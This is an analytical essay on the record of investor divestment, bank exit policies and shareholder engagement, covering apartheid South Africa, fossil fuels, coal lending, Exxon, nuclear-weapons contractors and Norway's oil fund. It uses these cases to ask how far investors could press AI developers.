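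*The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) tested whether pressure over South Africa hurt companies with operations there. It used event studies, which compare a share's return around an announcement with the return predicted from the market's movement. The announcements included new laws, shareholder pressure and companies' own decisions to leave South Africa. They had little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's financial markets. There was weak evidence that institutions bought more of a company's shares after it left the country.

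Teoh and colleagues attribute the result to how little business most companies did in South Africa. If a company earned 1% of its profits there, even a boycott that made that business worthless should have lowered its share price by only about 1%, and many shares move that much on an ordinary day. Event studies also measure only the effect of unexpected news. If investors already expected a pension fund to sell, the price would have adjusted before the announcement.

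The study is therefore good evidence that the boycott did not hurt these companies' shareholders much, but weaker evidence about boycotts that target a company's main business, as a campaign against Anthropic would.

Ennis and Parkhill (1986) raised a similar doubt in *South African Divestment*, written during the campaign. American corporate investment was a small part of South Africa's economy, so they thought it unclear whether divestment would change the government's policies or help black South Africans.

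### Banks and sanctions

Defenders of the boycott can reply that share prices are a poor measure of its effect, because the financial damage to South Africa came from banks and foreign governments. In July 1985 Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. The rand collapsed, and by September the government had frozen repayments on about $14 billion of the country's foreign debt. The following year the US Congress overrode President Reagan's veto and passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which banned new American investment in South Africa and imports of its coal, steel and uranium.

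When a bank demanded repayment, foreign currency left South Africa and the government had trouble finding another lender, whereas a pension fund's sale of its General Motors shares took no money out of the country.

It is harder to say how much campaigners influenced the banks' withdrawal. Chase described its decision as commercial, since unrest had made the loans riskier. But churches and city governments had criticised banks for years over lending that earned them little, which presumably made it easier to leave. The share boycott may also have helped pass the sanctions by making apartheid an issue on American campuses and in city councils. South Africa's government also faced strikes and uprisings at home, and later the end of the Cold War, so nobody can isolate the effect of foreign finance with much confidence.

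### Counting fossil fuel commitments

The South African campaign inspired the one against fossil fuels. In 2012 the climate group 350.org asked institutions to stop new investments in fossil fuel companies immediately and to sell their existing shares and bonds in those companies within five years. Its founder, Bill McKibben, set out the case in Rolling Stone that July. The campaigners wanted companies to leave coal, oil and gas in the ground, and governments to tax carbon or ban further drilling.

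Universities were early targets of divestment campaigns. Barron, Venator and colleagues count more than 140 American colleges and universities that have announced some divestment since 2012. A first group made announcements by 2017, then the pace slowed until about 2019, when it picked up again. In the early years, slightly more institutions formally refused to divest than committed to it, and those that refused had more money. Refusals have since declined.

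CleanTechnica's *Trillions Of Dollars Committed To Fossil Fuel Divestment* (2025) reports that the campaign group Stand.earth, which keeps the main database, counted 1,667 institutions that had committed to divest from fossil fuels, with $40.76 trillion in assets. The dollar figure is the total value of everything the institutions manage. A university with a $10 billion endowment that promises to sell $5 million of coal shares adds $10 billion to the count. 350.org made the same point about an earlier total in *Divestment Commitments Pass the $3.4 trillion Mark at COP21* (2015), and added that some commitments were only partial. The Social Justice Resource Center's *Global Fossil Fuel Divestment Commitments Database* lists five kinds of commitment, ranging from "Fossil Free" to "Coal Only".

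According to Ansar and colleagues, in 2013 American university endowments had 2% to 3% of their assets in fossil fuel shares, British ones about 5%, and public pension funds 2% to 5%. If the institutions that committed to divest once held 2% to 5% of their assets in these shares, they could have sold at most roughly $0.8 trillion to $2 trillion worth. The true figure must be lower, because many promised to sell only part of their holdings.

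The headline total also changes for reasons largely unrelated to sales. It was $39.2 trillion across 1,485 institutions in October 2021, according to Stand.earth's *1485 institutions with assets over $39.2 Trillion have committed to divest* (2021). Over the next four years, the number of institutions rose by 12% and their total assets by only 4%, although American share prices rose by more than 40%. Either the new institutions were small or the asset figures in the database are not regularly updated.

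### Why stigma might matter more than sales

Ansar and colleagues expected the sale of shares to have little direct effect on oil and gas companies. They estimated that university endowments and public pension funds held $12 trillion in assets and could sell at most $240 billion to $600 billion of oil and gas shares, which they expected other investors to buy soon afterward. Earlier campaigns had also fallen far short of the maximum possible divestment. Over three decades, only about 80 institutions, out of probably more than 1,000, had substantially divested from tobacco companies.

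They thought stigma was a greater danger to the companies. When a respected university announces that it will no longer own shares in a company, it tells the public that the business is shameful, whatever happens to the share price. Able graduates may prefer to work elsewhere, suppliers may avoid the company, and politicians may find it easier to tax it than to associate with it. Even investors with no moral objection would then pay less for the shares, because they would expect lower or less certain profits.

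Ansar and colleagues' most important example was probably legislation. In almost every campaign they reviewed, including those over tobacco, South Africa and Darfur, campaigners successfully lobbied for laws that restricted the targeted companies. But a public angry enough to support divestment may also demand legislation, so the laws might have passed without divestment. The campaigns they studied had also become well known, which made them more likely to have had some political success.

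Ansar and colleagues expected stigma to spread unevenly. A company can distance itself from its industry by changing its business, which leaves a few scapegoats to take most of the blame. Coal companies seemed the most vulnerable because they were small, their shares traded less easily, and their product was the dirtiest. Even in coal, the researchers did not expect stigma to put the whole industry out of business.

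Their work, which the environmental group WWF-UK helped fund, is a qualitative forecast and does not estimate how much stigma lowers profits. To illustrate how stigma affects prices, they compared ExxonMobil, worth $407 billion in June 2013, with Rosneft, a Russian oil company worth $88 billion that produced slightly more oil. They attributed the gap to the stigma of Rosneft's poor governance. But shareholders of a company controlled by the Russian state had reason to fear that they would never receive its profits, which is different from moral disapproval.

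Events since 2013 give the forecast mixed support. Many institutions did single out coal. Between 2014 and the early 2020s, enrolment in petroleum engineering at American universities fell by about three-quarters, which fits the prediction about recruitment, though oil prices also crashed in 2014. Not all politicians reacted as the campaigners had hoped. Congress has not passed a carbon tax, and in 2021 Texas passed a law against financial firms that boycott energy companies. A Texas school fund later withdrew $8.5 billion from BlackRock.

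### Do shunned companies pay more for capital?

Many institutions have avoided tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies for decades, so these industries offer a longer record. In *The Price of Sin*, Hong and Kacperczyk (2009) compared American companies in these industries with similar companies in other industries. Pension funds and other institutions sensitive to public opinion held less stock in the tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies, whose shares returned roughly 3% a year more than comparable stocks. If investors demanded that extra return because others refused to buy, the companies were paying considerably more for capital than most models of divestment predict.

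Blitz and Fabozzi (2017), in *Sin Stocks Revisited*, found that the extra return disappeared once they allowed for the companies' high profitability and cautious investment, which tend to go with higher returns in any industry. Hong and Kacperczyk also recognised that tobacco companies faced unusual lawsuits, and investors would want compensation for that risk even if nobody had divested.

Researchers have a similar dispute about carbon emissions. Bolton and Kacperczyk (2021) found that shares in American companies with higher emissions earned higher returns, which they interpreted as compensation for carbon risk. Aswani and colleagues found no such relationship when they used emissions reported by companies instead of a data vendor's estimates, or when they adjusted emissions for company size. Even a reliable difference in returns would not prove that divestment caused it, because investors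 could also demand higher returns from polluters if they expect a carbon tax.

Berk and van Binsbergen, whose formula predicts a tiny effect, also looked for one in market data. They examined companies that joined or left an American index of socially responsible stocks and could not detect a change in their cost of capital. The test is useful because it follows the same companies over time, but it covers too little divestment to show what might happen if most investors refused to buy.

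### Banks that stopped lending to coal

*Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that withholding money can work. It examines banks' promises to limit or end the financing of coal mines and coal-fired power stations. It identifies 82 banks that issued such policies between 2014 and 2021 and had previously supplied about 60% of the coal industry's debt.

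The promises varied widely. The Japanese bank MUFG ruled out loans for new coal power stations and for mines that remove mountaintops. Barclays set dates by which it would stop financing companies that earned more than a given share of their revenue from coal. Green and Vallee scored each policy by the fraction of possible coal financing it banned, and gave MUFG 0.14 and Barclays 0.93.

They then calculated how exposed each coal company was:

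**Exposure of a company in a given year = the sum, over its banks, of (share of its 2009–2013 financing from that bank × strength of that bank's policy in that year)**

A company that had raised half its money through a bank with a score of 0.9 and half through one with a score of 0.1 would have an exposure of 0.5. Because each bank's share of the company's funding was measured before the policies, a company could not lower its measured exposure by moving to another bank. Green and Vallee compared companies in the same country and of similar size, so a national carbon tax or a general fall in demand for coal should have affected companies with high and low exposure alike.

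Their borrowing data cover 486 coal companies and their subsidiaries, which produce about 75% of the world's coal, from 2005 to 2021. Companies with exposure one standard deviation higher raised 20% less debt a year. Borrowing fell most among small companies and mining companies. The exposed companies did not detectably replace the money by finding new banks or issuing shares.

The loss of credit also seems to have closed power stations. After 2015, a plant whose owner's exposure was one standard deviation higher was 41% more likely to close in a given year, so if 2 plants in 100 would normally close, nearly 3 would. Exposure did not predict closures before 2015, which makes it less likely that the banks had simply been lending to owners of failing plants.

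Green and Vallee first estimated that the policies had prevented about one gigaton of greenhouse gas emissions from coal plants. They called this an upper bound because other power stations, some of them burning gas, would have replaced part of the electricity. They suggested half that amount as a conservative net figure. In the version published in 2025, they estimate 0.62 gigaton. Coal power stations emit roughly 10 gigatons a year, so the policies prevented about 1% of their emissions over the period.

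The method has weaknesses. Five banks carry 88% of the weight in the main estimate, so an unnoticed problem among their borrowers could distort the result. The researchers had emissions data only for plants in the United States, the European Union and Australia, while most of the world's coal plants are in Asia. They also could not follow individual mines as closely as power stations.

Companies might also find other lenders after a few years. Green and Vallee quote the finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian mining company, who said in 2023 that it was "increasingly difficult being a coal producer to attract external funding". But in 2024 Whitehaven borrowed about $1.1 billion, largely from private credit funds, to help buy two mines.

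### Why other bank promises failed

*Can Banks Save Mountains?* (Haushalter, Henry and Iliev, 2023) studied bank policies against mountaintop removal, in which miners blast away a summit to reach the coal. These policies did not meaningfully change average bank lending or the amount of mining. Larger banks, banks under media pressure and banks in the affected states were more likely to cut their loans. The researchers think banks announced the policies because they were under pressure and wanted to improve their green image.

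Green and Vallee describe other cases that help explain the difference. When the US Justice Department's Operation Choke Point discouraged some banks from serving businesses such as payday lenders, only a small set of banks withdrew, and the businesses that lost credit found new lenders. In another study, banks that made broad climate commitments did not divest more than banks that made none. In a third, banks that joined a scheme for science-based climate targets reduced some companies' access to capital but did not reduce emissions.

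Unlike the failed commitments, the coal policies named a particular industry and often a particular kind of loan, so outsiders could check whether a bank had complied. The banks that adopted them had also supplied most of the industry's debt, so a company that lost one lender had fewer others to approach. A bank's promise to "support responsible AI" would resemble the failed commitments. Refusing to finance data centres for developers without outside safety tests would be closer to the coal policies, but only if most other lenders did the same.

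### Has the world invested less in fossil fuels?

Investment has moved towards cleaner energy. The OECD (2026) calculates that low-carbon energy received 7% of the world's fixed investment in 2024 and fossil fuels 4%. Divestment is unlikely to explain most of the difference, because solar panels and batteries became much cheaper and governments subsidised them. Coal use has not fallen. The International Energy Agency put world demand at about 8.8 billion tonnes in 2024, then a record. Bank policies can lead some coal plants to close earlier than planned while companies elsewhere build new ones.

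Changes of ownership may also make divestment look more effective than it is. Green and Vallee cite work by Duchin and colleagues (2022) on companies that sold polluting plants because of environmental pressure. The plants polluted just as much under their new owners. A fund that owned only the sellers could therefore report lower emissions even though total emissions had not fallen.

Many large banks and funds have since retreated from their climate commitments. Bank of America had promised not to finance new coal mines or coal power stations, but in late 2023 it replaced that promise with extra review of such deals. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members promised to align their lending with climate targets. The alliance closed in October 2025. BlackRock left a similar group for fund managers in January 2025,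 and that group suspended its work within days.

Banks that leave an alliance need not resume lending to coal, and some kept their own policies. But the 65 largest banks provided $869 billion of financing to fossil fuel companies in 2024, about $162 billion more than in 2023, according to *Banking on Climate Chaos* (2025) by Rainforest Action Network and its partners. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Credible climate financing and fossil fuel phase-out commitments* assesses 400 influential financial institutions and describes promises to phase out fossil fuels as still marginal.

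Political and legal pressure contributed to the retreat. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, claiming that the three had broken antitrust law by using their combined holdings in coal companies to reduce coal output. The firms denied it. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in August 2025.

The lawsuit could discourage these managers from acting together to press AI developers. If they backed the same safety rule at every developer and the rule delayed every developer's next model, customers might argue that the managers had organised a joint cut in supply. A joint request for disclosure would probably carry less legal risk than a joint request to slow down.

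### How often engagement works

*Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) uses the private records of a large fund manager that regularly pressed companies on environmental, social and governance issues. The records cover 2,152 attempts to influence 613 American companies from 1999 to 2009. They include what the manager asked for and whether the company eventually agreed, so the researchers could count failed attempts, which investors rarely publicise.

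About 18% of the engagements succeeded, usually after two or three rounds of contact over about a year and a half. Engagements on environmental and social issues succeeded more often when several investors took part, and companies that cared about their reputation were more likely to comply.

In the year after the first contact, the companies' shares outperformed those of comparable companies by 2.3% on average. The figure was 7.1% when the company agreed to the request and about zero when it refused. The investor therefore seems to have lost nothing when companies refused, which weakens the argument that such campaigns distract managers at shareholders' expense.

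It is less certain that the requests caused the gains. The manager chose its targets, and a company that was already improving might have had both a rising share price and the time to meet an investor's request. The manager also decided what counted as a success. The results come from one unusually committed investor, and a fund that sends form letters is unlikely to do as well.

The slow pace of investor engagement is a problem for AI. A frontier developer can release several models in a year and a half, so an investor who asked for a particular safety test might get it only after the model that caused the concern was obsolete. Requests for lasting procedures, such as outside testing before every major release, would suit engagement better.

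### Engine No. 1 and Exxon

In December 2020 a new investment firm, Engine No. 1, began a campaign to replace four of Exxon's twelve directors. It owned about 0.02% of Exxon's shares, a stake worth roughly $40 million. Six months later, shareholders elected three of its candidates over the board's opposition.

Exxon was unusually vulnerable to a shareholder campaign. Its returns had trailed those of other large oil companies for years, and it lost $22.4 billion in 2020, when the pandemic reduced demand for fuel. Engine No. 1 could therefore argue that the board had wasted shareholders' money and had no credible plan for a world that used less oil. Fund managers who didn't care about the climate could support the campaign because of the wasted money alone.

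The firm also chose candidates whom investors could take seriously as oil company directors. Gregory Goff had run a large American refiner, Kaisa Hietala had built up the renewable fuels business at the Finnish company Neste, and Alexander Karsner had been a senior official at the US Department of Energy. The large California teachers' pension fund backed the campaign from the start, and other public pension funds followed. ISS recommended all three candidates and BlackRock voted for them, while Vanguard and State Street each supported two.

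Engine No. 1 spent about $12.5 million on the contest, nearly a third of what its stake was worth at the start. It could win with so few shares because Exxon gives every share one vote and has no controlling shareholder. The three largest index-fund managers together held about a fifth of the stock, and they had to choose between two lists of board candidates rather than endorse an advisory report.

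Exxon changed less than Engine No. 1's victory suggested it would. In January 2022 it announced a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, but the goal excluded the far larger emissions from customers burning its fuels. Exxon had also cut its planned investment to $20–25 billion a year, as critics wanted, but it announced the cut a week before Engine No. 1 made its campaign public.

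Exxon later increased its output, from 3.7 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 2021 to 4.7 million in 2025. Higher oil prices after Russia invaded Ukraine had made production much more profitable, and in 2024 Exxon completed its purchase of the shale producer Pioneer for about $60 billion in stock. In January 2024 Exxon also sued the Dutch group Follow This and Arjuna Capital, the firm behind the sexual harassment proposal at Microsoft, to keep their climate proposal off its ballot. They withdrew the proposal, and a judge later dismissed the case.

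Three of the twelve directors could not have imposed a different strategy, and nobody outside the boardroom knows whether they tried. The investment firm Engine No. 1 had also promised shareholders better returns, which they received. In 2025 it announced a partnership with the oil company Chevron to build gas-fired power stations for AI data centres.

A similar contest at Microsoft would be possible but difficult. Since 2022, SEC rules have required both sides in a contested election to list all the candidates on their voting cards, which makes it easier for shareholders to replace a single director. But Engine No. 1 could point to years of poor returns as well as climate change. A dissident at Microsoft would need a comparable financial argument, perhaps after a costly accident or heavy losses on data centres. An argument about data-centre losses might win seats for directors who wanted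 to spend less on AI, whether or not they cared about safety.

### How AI developers differ from coal companies

Coal companies were already in decline before banks stopped lending to them. Gas, wind and solar power could replace much of the coal they sold, and banks that expected demand to fall could stop lending without losing much profit. AI developers, by contrast, have fast-growing sales, and investors compete to buy their shares. A bank that refused to finance a data centre today might lose the fees to a rival.

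Some AI companies, such as the smaller cloud providers Nscale and Lambda, resemble the coal companies that Green and Vallee found most vulnerable. AI chips become outdated within a few years, whereas a coal plant can run for decades once it is paid for. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier must therefore keep raising money or earn enough to replace its chips. If lenders stopped funding developers after AI revenue fell, they would have less time to adapt than coal companies had.

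Coal companies also depended heavily on banks. Ansar and colleagues recommended pressing large banks to adopt a common set of lending principles modelled on the Sullivan Principles, a code of conduct for American companies in South Africa. AI developers have more sources of money, including private credit funds and suppliers that give them credit, such as Broadcom. A chip company that gives a customer credit would be unlikely to adopt a code that might reduce that customer's orders.

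Stigma might reach AI developers by other routes, and the most promising is probably through their staff. A developer needs a fairly small number of skilled people to train a frontier model, and OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 how quickly they could overrule a board. If working at one developer became embarrassing, its researchers could move to a competitor, which would give the developer a strong reason to improve its conduct. But if working anywhere in the industry became embarrassing, the researchers most worried about safety might leave first, and those who remained might be less careful.

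Customers could also respond by switching to a developer with a better reputation. That pressure would be strongest against a single careless company and much weaker against AI as a whole, because a business that stopped using AI might fall behind its competitors.

Campaigners might have less success using stigma to lower the share prices of AI developers than those of coal companies. If they warn that an AI model is powerful enough to be dangerous, some investors may conclude that it is powerful enough to make a lot of money. Warnings that coal was destroying the climate gave investors no reason to expect higher profits from coal.

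Legislators can act on a divestment even if the share price doesn't fall. If a large pension fund sold its AI holdings and publicly named the safety tests the developers had refused, the announcement could give legislators a news story and a draft list of requirements. It could also provoke a law against the pension fund, as Texas's response to fossil fuel divestment shows.

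## Nuclear-weapons divestment as a precedent

People who worry about advanced AI mostly fear a catastrophe, as they might with nuclear weapons, rather than gradual damage like that from coal. For more than a decade, campaigners have asked investors to avoid companies that build nuclear weapons, but no contractor appears to have given up the work as a result. Norway's government fund is the best-known investor to exclude these companies. In November 2025, Norway suspended the fund's ethical rules, mainly because it feared the fund would have to sell shares in Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet.

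### Who builds the weapons and who finances them

Governments own nuclear weapons but pay private contractors to build and maintain much of the equipment. Northrop Grumman is developing the next American land-based nuclear missile, General Dynamics builds submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and Honeywell runs a government plant that makes parts for warheads. Nuclear work is a sideline for some contractors, such as Airbus, which mainly sells airliners but part-owns companies that build France's nuclear missiles.

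The main record of who finances nuclear-weapons companies is *Don't Bank on the Bomb*, a series of reports by the Dutch peace group PAX and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. The latest edition, *Investing in the Arms Race* (Muñoz and Snyder 2026), profiles 25 companies that supply important parts or services for warheads or for the missiles and submarines designed to carry them.

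The reports count loans, help with selling new shares and bonds, and existing holdings of at least 0.5% of a company's shares or bonds. A threshold of 0.1% would have put nearly 3,000 institutions on the list, according to Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Who invests?*. At 0.5%, Muñoz and Snyder found 301 institutions, up from 260 in the previous edition, which covered 24 companies.

| Year of analysis | Shares and bonds held | Loans and help with new issues |
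|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $461 billion | $286 billion |
| 2023 | $477 billion | $276 billion |
| 2024 | $514 billion | $270 billion |
| 2025 | $709 billion | $300 billion |

These totals overstate what investors put into nuclear weapons, because a loan to Boeing counts in full even if Boeing spends it on airliners. Muñoz and Snyder reply that a loan for one purpose frees a company's other money for weapons. The figures also use market prices, and many defence shares rose steeply over that period, so part of the jump in 2025 reflects higher prices rather than new money.

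The number of investors is a poor guide to how much money the companies can raise. That number fell by a quarter between 2021 and 2024, according to Muñoz's *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry*, but the value of the shares on the list rose from $454 billion in 2022 to $508 billion in 2024. Economic models of divestment predict this pattern. Four American fund managers (Vanguard, BlackRock, Capital Group and State Street) now hold just over half of the $709 billion.

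Far fewer institutions have pledged not to invest in nuclear weapons. In early 2022, PAX and ICAN counted 101 with some policy against it and considered 59 of those policies comprehensive.

### What the 2017 treaty gave investors

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021, bans its members from making or possessing nuclear weapons or helping anyone else do so. It does not mention investment, but campaigners argue that financing a manufacturer counts as help.

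The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons made it easier for funds to defend excluding companies that work on nuclear weapons. The older Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states, so a fund that refused to own Boeing had to explain what was wrong with a lawful sale to the American government. After 2017 the fund could say that it was following international law, which protects its managers from the charge of imposing their own morals on savers. A group of 131 institutional investors with more than $4 trillion in assets has expressed support for the 2017 treaty, according to Salisbury CND's *At Great Cost*, but that support does not commit them to sell any holdings.

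Almost none of the relevant investors are in countries legally bound by the treaty. According to Hiroshima Prefecture (2026), it had 74 members at the end of 2025, and the nuclear-armed states and their allies still opposed it. Of the 301 institutions on the campaigners' list, only three, all South African, come from countries that have joined. Norway has not joined, and its fund began excluding nuclear weapons companies more than a decade before the treaty existed.

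Snyder said that the treaty had "created a movement towards divestment" (Common Dreams, 2018). The report she was presenting also found that investment in the companies had risen by $81 billion in a year.

### Why some companies stopped making cluster munitions

Campaigners had more success with cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Some of the bombs don't explode when they land and kill civilians years later. More than 100 countries have joined a 2008 convention that bans these weapons. Belgium banned investment in their makers in 2007, and several other countries, including the Netherlands, later passed similar laws.

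Singapore Technologies Engineering announced in 2015 that it no longer made cluster munitions. Textron, the last American manufacturer, followed in 2016, citing falling orders and difficulty getting political approval for exports. A few months earlier, the US government had held up deliveries to Saudi Arabia. The United States never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, so the stigma against these weapons seems to have affected even a company whose government still considered them lawful. Investors may have contributed to that stigma, but the lack of customers explains Textron's decision better.

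The clearest case of investor influence is Hanwha, a South Korean conglomerate that also sells solar panels in Europe. European funds had excluded the whole group because it made cluster munitions. In 2020 Hanwha moved its cluster munitions business into a separate company, which made the group acceptable to more investors, but production continued under a different owner.

Cluster munitions were a small part of what these companies sold, and armies could use other weapons instead. A contractor could stop making them without losing much revenue, especially once foreign buyers had disappeared. By contrast, no nuclear-armed government has stopped ordering warheads because of the 2017 treaty. Textron is one of the 25 companies in the latest nuclear report.

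### Europe reopens defence investment

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European governments wanted private money for rearmament, and arms companies lobbied to be treated as sustainable investments. Several investors then relaxed their rules on nuclear weapons. SEB, a Swedish bank, now deals with nuclear weapons companies based in NATO countries. The German insurer Allianz let its sustainable funds invest in such companies. PFA, a Danish pension fund that had excluded all such companies, opened its portfolio to companies such as Airbus and BAE Systems, citing global tensions.

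In a December 2025 notice, the European Commission narrowed the range of weapons that its sustainable finance rules treat as unacceptable. It replaced the term "controversial weapons" with "prohibited weapons", which covers only landmines, cluster munitions, and chemical and biological weapons. It expressly left out nuclear weapons, although a group of 12 European financial institutions had asked for a wider definition earlier that year. The notice does not mention autonomous weapons, one of the few uses of AI that investors might recognise as a distinct product. Funds can still choose to exclude any of these weapons.

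The investor exclusions that survived cover weapons that most European governments have banned, while governments that rely on nuclear weapons for their defence have pressed investors to accept these weapons. An ethical rule seems to last much longer if the investor's home government agrees with it.

### Norway's fund and the large technology companies

Norway invests its oil and gas revenue abroad through the Government Pension Fund Global, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, worth about $2.3 trillion. In 2004, parliament set ethical guidelines that barred the fund from investing in companies that made certain products, including nuclear weapons or their key components. The guidelines also allowed the fund to exclude companies for their conduct, such as contributing to serious human rights violations.

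An independent Council on Ethics investigated companies, which could take years, and recommended exclusions to the central bank's board, which usually agreed. The council then published its reasoning in full. MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*, a Reuters report, calls these documents a unique source of information for the public and other investors.

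The same report lists 14 companies excluded over nuclear weapons: Airbus, BAE Systems, Boeing, BWX Technologies, Fluor, General Dynamics, Huntington Ingalls, Jacobs Solutions, L3Harris, Larsen & Toubro, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Safran and Thales. A Norwegian campaign paper, *Argumentasjonsnotat 2025* (2025), also lists Honeywell. The fund still held about $6.1 billion in the 25 companies the campaigners profile, presumably in those it had not excluded, such as Rolls-Royce and RTX.

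The crisis began over a company's conduct, not nuclear weapons. In August 2025, on the council's advice, the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar because Israel was using the company's bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank. The US government protested. On 4 November parliament voted 85 to 17 to change the rules, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025). The minority Labour government won with conservative votes, against the left-wing parties that normally support it.

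Norway suspended its oil fund's ethics rules mainly because it feared the fund would have to sell its shares in large technology companies. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg said the fund might have had to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet because of their work for the Israeli government, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025). He worried that the Caterpillar case had set a "template". Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) puts the technology holdings at risk at up to $230 billion, or about 11% of the fund. The government denied that it had acted for fear of upsetting the United States.

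The objection to these companies concerned a customer's use of their services, as did the shareholder proposal at Microsoft, rather than the risk that their models might escape control. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* names AI among the reasons the council might have recommended excluding large technology companies in future.

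Stoltenberg told parliament that the seven most valuable companies made up 16% of the fund's shares, according to European Pensions' *Norway’s parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*. The fund aims to track the world market closely, and it could exclude 14 weapons contractors and still stay fairly close. But if it excluded Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon and they did well, Norwegians would be poorer. LO, the country's largest trade union federation, says the risk of straying from the market index is a central reason for the review. Large AI companies' size therefore gives them a protection from exclusion that Lockheed Martin did not have.

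Since the vote, the council has sent its recommendations to the fund's managers instead of the central bank's board, and the fund had made no ethical divestments by mid-October 2026. On 15 October, a government-appointed committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, proposed letting the fund buy nuclear weapons companies based in the United States, Britain and France, while keeping the exclusions for landmines, cluster munitions, and chemical and biological weapons. The council would still assess companies but could no longer recommend excluding them, according to Observator News' *Fondul suveran al Norvegiei, cel mai mare din lume, ar putea începe*. Tveitdal (2026) reported in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* that the committee would also allow economic considerations to override ethical ones.

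Stoltenberg calls it a paradox that Norway relies on NATO's nuclear weapons but cannot invest in the companies that make them. The Norwegian church answers that a country that buys a weapon makes a single purchase, whereas a shareholder owns part of the company and profits from everything it does. The head of the oil fund's ethics council, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, says he will resign if the changes pass, according to ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026). He argues that the old system kept decisions about individual companies out of politics.

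The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the government will make its own proposal in the spring. Labour may again need conservative votes, because the Greens and the Socialist Left oppose investment in nuclear weapons.

### Did contractors notice?

The closest example of a contractor leaving nuclear weapons work under pressure involved customers rather than investors. In 1986 the American campaign group INFACT began a boycott of General Electric, then a large nuclear weapons contractor. It asked households to avoid GE's light bulbs and hospitals to avoid its scanners. GE agreed in 1992 to sell its aerospace division to Martin Marietta, and INFACT called off the boycott. Shrinking defence budgets after the Cold War explain the sale at least as well as the boycott does. Martin Marietta later became part of Lockheed Martin, one of today's main nuclear weapons contractors.

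Jacobs Solutions left the campaigners' list more recently by a similar route. In 2024 it spun off the business that helps manage America's former nuclear test site in Nevada, and that business merged into another contractor, Amentum. Amentum continued the work and replaced Jacobs on the list.

There is little direct evidence on financing costs, but the large contractors do not look short of money. Their loans and new issues rose by 11% between the last two editions of the report. They also need less outside capital than AI developers, because governments often pay for weapons in stages as the work proceeds. Lockheed Martin spent about $6 billion buying back its own shares in 2023, which suggests it was not struggling to raise money.

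Small suppliers may have suffered more. European arms companies have complained for years that banks turn small firms away, which would fit the evidence that lenders' coal policies hit small companies hardest. The industry's lobbying also suggests that exclusion was at least a nuisance. But those complaints are about defence in general, and companies that want cheaper finance have a reason to exaggerate.

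### The campaign against legitimacy

PAX and ICAN want divestment to make nuclear weapons disreputable, as campaigners have tried to do with fossil fuels, so that governments eventually find it harder to keep them. They would not judge divestment mainly by its effect on financing costs. The Norwegian Red Cross told the Gjedrem committee that Norway's investments help set standards globally.

The reaction in Norway shows that some of the stigma survives. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that a Green politician called the proposal "completely crazy" and that the leader of Labour's own youth wing also attacked it. A government that wanted to buy shares in an ordinary engineering company would not meet such opposition from within its own party.

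But the stigma weakened quickly once Europeans felt threatened. According to ICAN's *Norwegian review recommends opening wealth fund to nuclear weapons producers*, Gjedrem argued that it is "ethical to produce nuclear weapons" within the limits of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Norway had led the way on divestment, yet after twenty years of exclusion it still had not settled the moral question. The nuclear-armed states are all modernising their arsenals, and some are expanding them. Campaigners can still argue that governments would have gone further without their pressure, although nobody has a good way to check.

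### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear contractors work for governments that will pay whatever the weapons cost. If investors drove the contractors out, a government could do the work itself, as Britain has since 2021, when it took its warhead manufacturer back into direct public ownership. AI developers sell mostly to businesses and individuals, who can move to a competitor. They also raise far more outside money, as Anthropic did in November 2026. Both differences should make AI developers easier for investors to influence, if enough investors wanted to.

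That advantage could shrink if governments come to depend on the developers for defence. In 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, a tiny part of their revenue. If an allied army relied on one of their models, a finance minister could make almost the same argument about the paradox as Stoltenberg did. The American protest over Caterpillar suggests that the US government would also object if a foreign state fund sold its shares in an American AI company on ethical grounds.

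AI campaigners have no treaty like the one on nuclear weapons. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it regulates how AI is used and does not ban frontier models. When the Dutch pension fund ABP decided in 2018 to sell its nuclear weapons and tobacco shares, its criteria included whether the world would lose anything if the product disappeared and whether a global treaty aimed to eliminate it. Frontier AI models meet neither criterion for exclusion, because they help people write software and study diseases, and no global treaty aims to eliminate them.

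Dangerous AI is also harder to define than a nuclear weapon. Even for nuclear weapons, the Norwegian fund's exclusion list differs from the campaigners' list, and PAX (2019) asked the council to change its screening and exclude more companies. A fund could define dangerous AI by the computing power used in training, but it would then exclude careful and careless developers alike. It would probably do better to judge conduct, for example by excluding any developer that releases a major model without outside testing. But someone would then have to investigate each company and defend the decision. The Norwegian council did that kind of work, and parliament suspended the council's powers when it looked as though companies that develop AI might be excluded.

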